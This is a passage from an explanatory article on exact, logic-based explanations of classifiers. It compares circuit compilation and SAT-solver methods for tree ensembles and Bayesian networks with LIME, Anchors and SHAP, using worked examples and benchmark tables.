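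However, different trees test the same features, so these plain circuits are generally not or-decomposable, and complete reasons cannot be computed from them in linear time. To get tractable circuits, Ji and Darwiche turn each comparator into an operation that merges two decision graphs and keeps track of the values still possible on each path. They have no useful bound on how long this takes, and in practice it is far slower than building a plain circuit. For a thyroid dataset with 100 trees, a plain circuit took 0.7 seconds per class and a tractable one took 2,228 seconds. The slowest dataset, on wines, took an average of 3,155 seconds per class with only 25 trees. Ji and Darwiche compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets. The maximum depth was again 4, so they did not test the method on deeper trees.

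Once the circuit was built, listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision took less than a second on average for 15 of the 19 datasets. The slowest was ionosphere, which has 34 features. Its decisions had an average of 761 sufficient reasons, and listing them took 77 seconds.

Ties make merging the other classes unreliable for targeted contrastive explanations, so Ji and Darwiche negate the target's class formula instead. This also finds changes that put the instance in a tie between the target and another class.

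They also measured robustness, the fewest features that must change to flip a decision. It equals the length of the shortest necessary reason, so Luna's admission has a robustness of 1 and Robin's has 2. The average was between 1.00 and 1.90 on every dataset. However, robustness ignores the size of each change, so moving a measurement across its whole range counts the same as moving it slightly past a threshold.

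### Compiling Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes the probabilistic dependencies between variables, and as a classifier it picks the most probable class given the features. Zhang and Darwiche compile such classifiers by fixing a few features at a time and checking whether the others still matter. The check uses a set of internal variables that separate the remaining features from the class and from the features already fixed. If a rival class is at least as probable as the target class for every state of those variables, no values of the remaining features can put the instance in the target class, so the algorithm can skip all their combinations. It builds a circuit for the instances outside the target class and negates it, which yields an or-decomposable circuit for the target class.

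Zhang and Darwiche compared this algorithm with an earlier one from Darwiche's group on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features. With a limit of four hours per problem, the new algorithm solved 492 and the old one solved 166. On four hard problems from a single network, the smallest gain was a drop from 26,614 seconds to 1,936, while the time for another problem fell from 24,374 seconds to 30. The circuits can be very compact, with one using 2,453 nodes to represent a class of about 1.7 million instances.

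In the worst case, the running time is still exponential in a measure that depends on the structure of the network and the number of features. The new algorithm also handles more than two classes, but the benchmark does not test this because the old algorithm cannot handle more than two. Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the multi-class case only with a small medical example with three classes and 18 possible instances.

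### Solvers as an alternative to compilation

Finding a single explanation does not require compilation. It can be done with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) encodes a whole forest as a formula and uses the solver to check whether any instance has certain feature values but a different class. If none does, those values guarantee the decision. The greedy method described above then finds a sufficient reason with about one such check per feature.

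The encoding uses auxiliary variables to count the votes, since writing a majority as an "and" of clauses takes exponential space without them. Ji and Darwiche point out that an encoding with auxiliary variables is not a class formula, so it cannot be used directly to compute complete or general reasons. They acknowledge that solver-based methods can handle more trees than any other approach, citing *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza and others, 2025) among other papers, but note that these methods are normally designed to compute one explanation at a time.

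Izza and colleagues tested forests of 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6 on 31 datasets. Computing a sufficient reason took 0.01 to 2.78 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and computing a contrastive explanation averaged less than a second on every dataset. The table compares their times with those of Ji and Darwiche on five datasets that both groups used.

| Dataset | Trees compiled | Compilation, per class | All sufficient reasons after compilation | One sufficient reason by solver, 100 trees |
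|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 2,228 s | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |
| ionosphere | 16 | 455 s | 77 s | 0.03 s |
| ring | 25 | 512 s | 7.4 s | 0.25 s |
| waveform-21 | 9 | 156 s | 0.7 s | 0.34 s |
| wine-recognition | 25 | 3,155 s | 1.3 s | 0.07 s |

The groups used different computers and trained their forests with different software, so only large differences in running time are meaningful. The thyroid dataset allows the closest comparison, because both forests had 100 trees of depth 4 and about the same number of nodes. Compiling its three classes took about 6,700 seconds, long enough for the solver to find roughly 50,000 sufficient reasons.

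The solver-based tools of Izza and colleagues can list explanations one after another as well as find single ones. They also work for boosted trees, which add up weighted scores instead of counting votes. Their test of individual fairness checks whether a classifier is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. It took less than half a second on each of four datasets and found violations in three of them.

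Izza and colleagues also computed the smallest contrastive explanations for their forests of 100 trees. These contained 1.79 features on average, so the low robustness that Ji and Darwiche found also occurs in forests too large to compile. Compilation is worthwhile mainly when someone has very many decisions to explain, or wants the complete or general reason itself.

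## Comparison with LIME, Anchors and SHAP

The most widely used explanation methods do not use a class formula. They run the classifier on many inputs and summarise its outputs, so they avoid the computation that compilation requires. Their explanations differ from sufficient and necessary reasons in both what they measure and how reliable they are.

### What the three methods compute

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, randomly changes the instance many times and records the classifier's outputs. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to these outputs, giving more weight to inputs closer to the instance. The coefficients of this model are attribution scores, one per feature.

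Anchors, a 2018 method by the same three researchers, searches for a short list of the instance's feature values that preserves the decision with high probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary at random. A sufficient reason must preserve the decision whatever values the other features take, so Darwiche and Ji count Anchors among the methods that approximate sufficient reasons.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, also produces attribution scores. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features, and the score of feature i is

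sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the size of S. The value v(S) is the classifier's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary at random. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in this average when i is also fixed. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering.

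*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a list of properties. One of these is that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the instance and the average output.

### One decision explained both ways

A classifier with three yes/no features outputs 1 when "x and (y or z)" is true, and all three features are true in the instance being explained. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/8. The score of x is the sum of the last column below.

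| Features already fixed | Average before fixing x | Average after fixing x | Weight | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| y | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| z | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| y and z | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The total is 11/24. The same calculation gives 1/12 for y and 1/12 for z, and the three scores add up to 5/8, the difference between 1 and 3/8.

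The sufficient reasons for this decision are {x, y} and {x, z}, and the necessary reasons are {x} and {y, z}. These reasons show that y and z can substitute for each other, and that changing x alone flips the decision while changing y alone does not. The three scores don't show any of this, but they do measure how much more x matters than y, which the reasons do not.

The scores also depend on how the inputs are distributed. If y is true 90% of the time instead of half the time, the scores of y and z both fall from 1/12 to 1/60, while the reasons stay the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution. The same change affects Anchors. With x true, the output is now 1 in 95% of cases, so a search for a rule that holds 90% of the time can stop at x alone, even though that rule fails whenever y and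 z are both false.

For Luna's admission, with all 32 applicants equally likely, the Shapley scores are 0.35 for her rich hometown, 0.17 for passing the exam, 0.08 each for good grades and work experience, and −0.06 for having applied before. The negative score is correct on average, because the classifier admits seven of the sixteen first-time applicants and five of the sixteen others. Yet having applied before is part of one of Luna's sufficient reasons, {e, not-f, r}, so a value that counts against a decision on average can still help guarantee it in combination with others.

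Scores are also an unreliable test for bias. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats a high Shapley value for a protected attribute, such as race, as a sign that the attribute plays a substantial role in the decision. But Robin's rich hometown has a score of 0.14, higher than the score for Luna's good grades, even though Robin would get in from any hometown.

SHAP has an advantage for explaining a probability or a risk score, because its value function v can average any numerical output. Darwiche's reasons explain only the decision, although *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends logic-based explanations to a model's confidence.

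### Testing LIME and Anchors against exact explanations

Ji and Darwiche object that LIME and Anchors give approximations, with no formal guarantee that an explanation is sufficient or necessary. However, neither their 2026 paper nor the 2022 paper experimentally compares exact methods with LIME or SHAP. The 2022 paper cites an earlier study by other researchers for evidence on the quality of such approximations.

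For that study, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained boosted trees on five public datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They explained every distinct instance with LIME and with Anchors. A solver then searched for another instance that had all the values in the explanation but belonged to a different class. LIME needs the number of features to return as an input, so they used the length of a minimal exact explanation.

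| Dataset | Instances | LIME: counterexample exists | Anchors: counterexample exists | LIME: sufficient and minimal | Anchors: sufficient and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

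The remaining explanations guaranteed the decision but included values that it did not need.

The test behind these figures is stricter than Anchors's own standard, which requires only that a rule hold with high probability. A single counterexample was enough to fail an explanation, even if that combination of values would never occur in practice, and the table does not show how common the counterexamples were. But some counterexamples do occur in the data. On a small model of animal species, Anchors explained why a pit viper is classified as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The exact explanation for the pit viper is longer: no feathers, milk, fins or legs, plus a backbone and a tail.

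Computing exact explanations did not always take much longer than running Anchors. Anchors took an average of 0.10 to 0.39 seconds per instance. Turning its answer into a minimal exact explanation took an average of 0.41 seconds or less on four of the datasets, but 8.3 seconds on the German credit data.

### The dispute over SHAP scores

Critics of SHAP usually complain that it estimates Shapley values by sampling, so it can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it occurs in no sufficient reason, and construct classifiers in which an irrelevant feature gets the highest score.

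One of these classifiers has four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when the fourth is true and exactly two of the first three are true. If all four are true, the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason consists of the values of the first three features. Those features have SHAP scores of −0.12 each, while the fourth, which is irrelevant, has a score of 0.17. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for every number of features from four up.

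The score of 0.17 is calculated correctly. The output is always 0 when the fourth feature is false, so fixing it at true raises the average. The fourth feature makes no difference to this decision because the other three values already determine the output. The example therefore shows that a Shapley score does not reliably measure a feature's relevance to a particular decision, although it is still a valid measure of average effect. The proofs do not show how often this happens in trained models.

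Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the problem to the function v and keep the Shapley formula. Their example is a model with two yes/no features. It outputs 1 whenever the first is true; otherwise it outputs −1/2 if the second is false and 3/2 if the second is true. When both features are true, the first guarantees the output by itself but has a score of 0. Fixing it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if the second feature is free and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already fixed, so the two effects cancel out.

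In their main repair, v(S) is 1 if the values in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. A feature's score is then the probability that fixing it completes the guarantee when features are fixed in random order. For "x and (y or z)" the new scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For Luna, having applied before now scores 1/30 instead of −0.06, because it completes the guarantee only when exactly e and r are already fixed. A feature's score is always above 0 if the feature is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

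Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard for a type of circuit on which the ordinary scores take polynomial time. The repaired scores also ignore how close a set of feature values comes to guaranteeing the decision. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) therefore proposes scores that also account for insufficient sets and measure how effectively each feature rules out inputs that would change the decision.

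In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs to make the repair practical. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. The average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of irises to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests, but they treat their own score as the correct answer, so the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree. Their guarantee also covers only the sample. For the digit images, the sample had about 2,930 inputs of 784 pixels each, so a set of pixels could count as sufficient just because no sampled image contradicted it.

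### The case for heuristics

LIME, Anchors and SHAP only need to run the classifier, so someone who can query a bank's model but cannot inspect it can still use them. Exact methods need the model as a formula, as Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge. Marques-Silva and colleagues also considered exact reasoning unlikely to scale to large models and datasets, so they resorted to sampling.

A compromise is to train a decision tree to imitate the large model and then reason exactly about the tree. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) offers this option in a tool for querying decision trees. The conclusions apply to the original model only where it agrees with the tree, so this approach loses the guarantee that distinguishes Darwiche's reasons from LIME.

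### Objections to exact reasons

Exact explanations can be too long or too numerous for a person to use. On the German credit data, Anchors returned 2.2 of the 21 features on average, while minimal exact explanations had 9.0. Searching for the shortest exact explanation reduced this to 6.3, but took 63 seconds on average. Exact explanations are longer because they allow no exceptions, so Anchors may be better for a person who can accept a few. The complete reason avoids a long list of explanations, but Darwiche acknowledges that it can also be too complex to interpret.

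Another problem is that a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the example of a dataset that records gender and pregnancy, in which no man can be pregnant. Darwiche's framework can handle this if we add the impossible instances to the class formula, so that they no longer count as counterexamples.

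However, excluding impossible instances can create spurious reasons. Suppose, in a variant of Cooper and Amgoud's example, that a classifier selects all women and ignores pregnancy. For a pregnant woman, {pregnant} now counts as a sufficient reason, because every pregnant person in the data is a woman. Cooper and Amgoud discard a reason if another covers the same possible instances and more. The reason {woman} covers every pregnant woman and other women too, so only {woman} remains.

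In another of their examples, there are 21 features, but the classifier uses only one, which is true exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. An instance in which every feature is true has 184,757 sufficient reasons, and the coverage rule leaves one. But Cooper and Amgoud show that these explanations are much harder to compute, and someone has to know the constraints and write them down.

SHAP faces the same difficulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes interventional Shapley values, which treat features as if they could be set independently, from conditional ones, which follow the observed distribution. Interventional values would include pregnant men in their averages. Conditional values would give pregnancy a score even though the classifier ignores it, a result much like the spurious reason {pregnant}. The paper defends both as answers to different questions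 and asks researchers to state which they use.

A third objection concerns instances that are only partly known. State and colleagues describe a tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 degrees and the heater's effect is unknown, there is no complete instance to explain. Their tool outputs the condition that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

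The complete reason is defined only for a full instance, but the class formula can answer some questions about partial ones. Suppose we know only that an applicant to Luna's programme passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Fixing e and r in the formula leaves "not-f or g or w", so the classifier will admit them if they have applied before, have good grades or have work experience. The water example is harder because its test adds two features, and dividing each feature into intervals cannot exactly capture a condition on their sum.

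### The digit network

Even a short, exact reason may not make a decision intelligible. Darwiche's group analysed a neural network that classifies black-and-white images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. For one image that the network classifies as 0, three white pixels guarantee the decision, even if the other 253 pixels are random noise.

This is useful to an engineer because it exposes a weakness that tests on ordinary digits could easily miss. But someone who wants to know what makes this image look like a 0 to the network learns very little from it, since three pixels do not look like a 0 and the reason does not explain why the network relies on them. Almost all of the images that the guarantee covers are not digits, so the network would never receive them in normal use.
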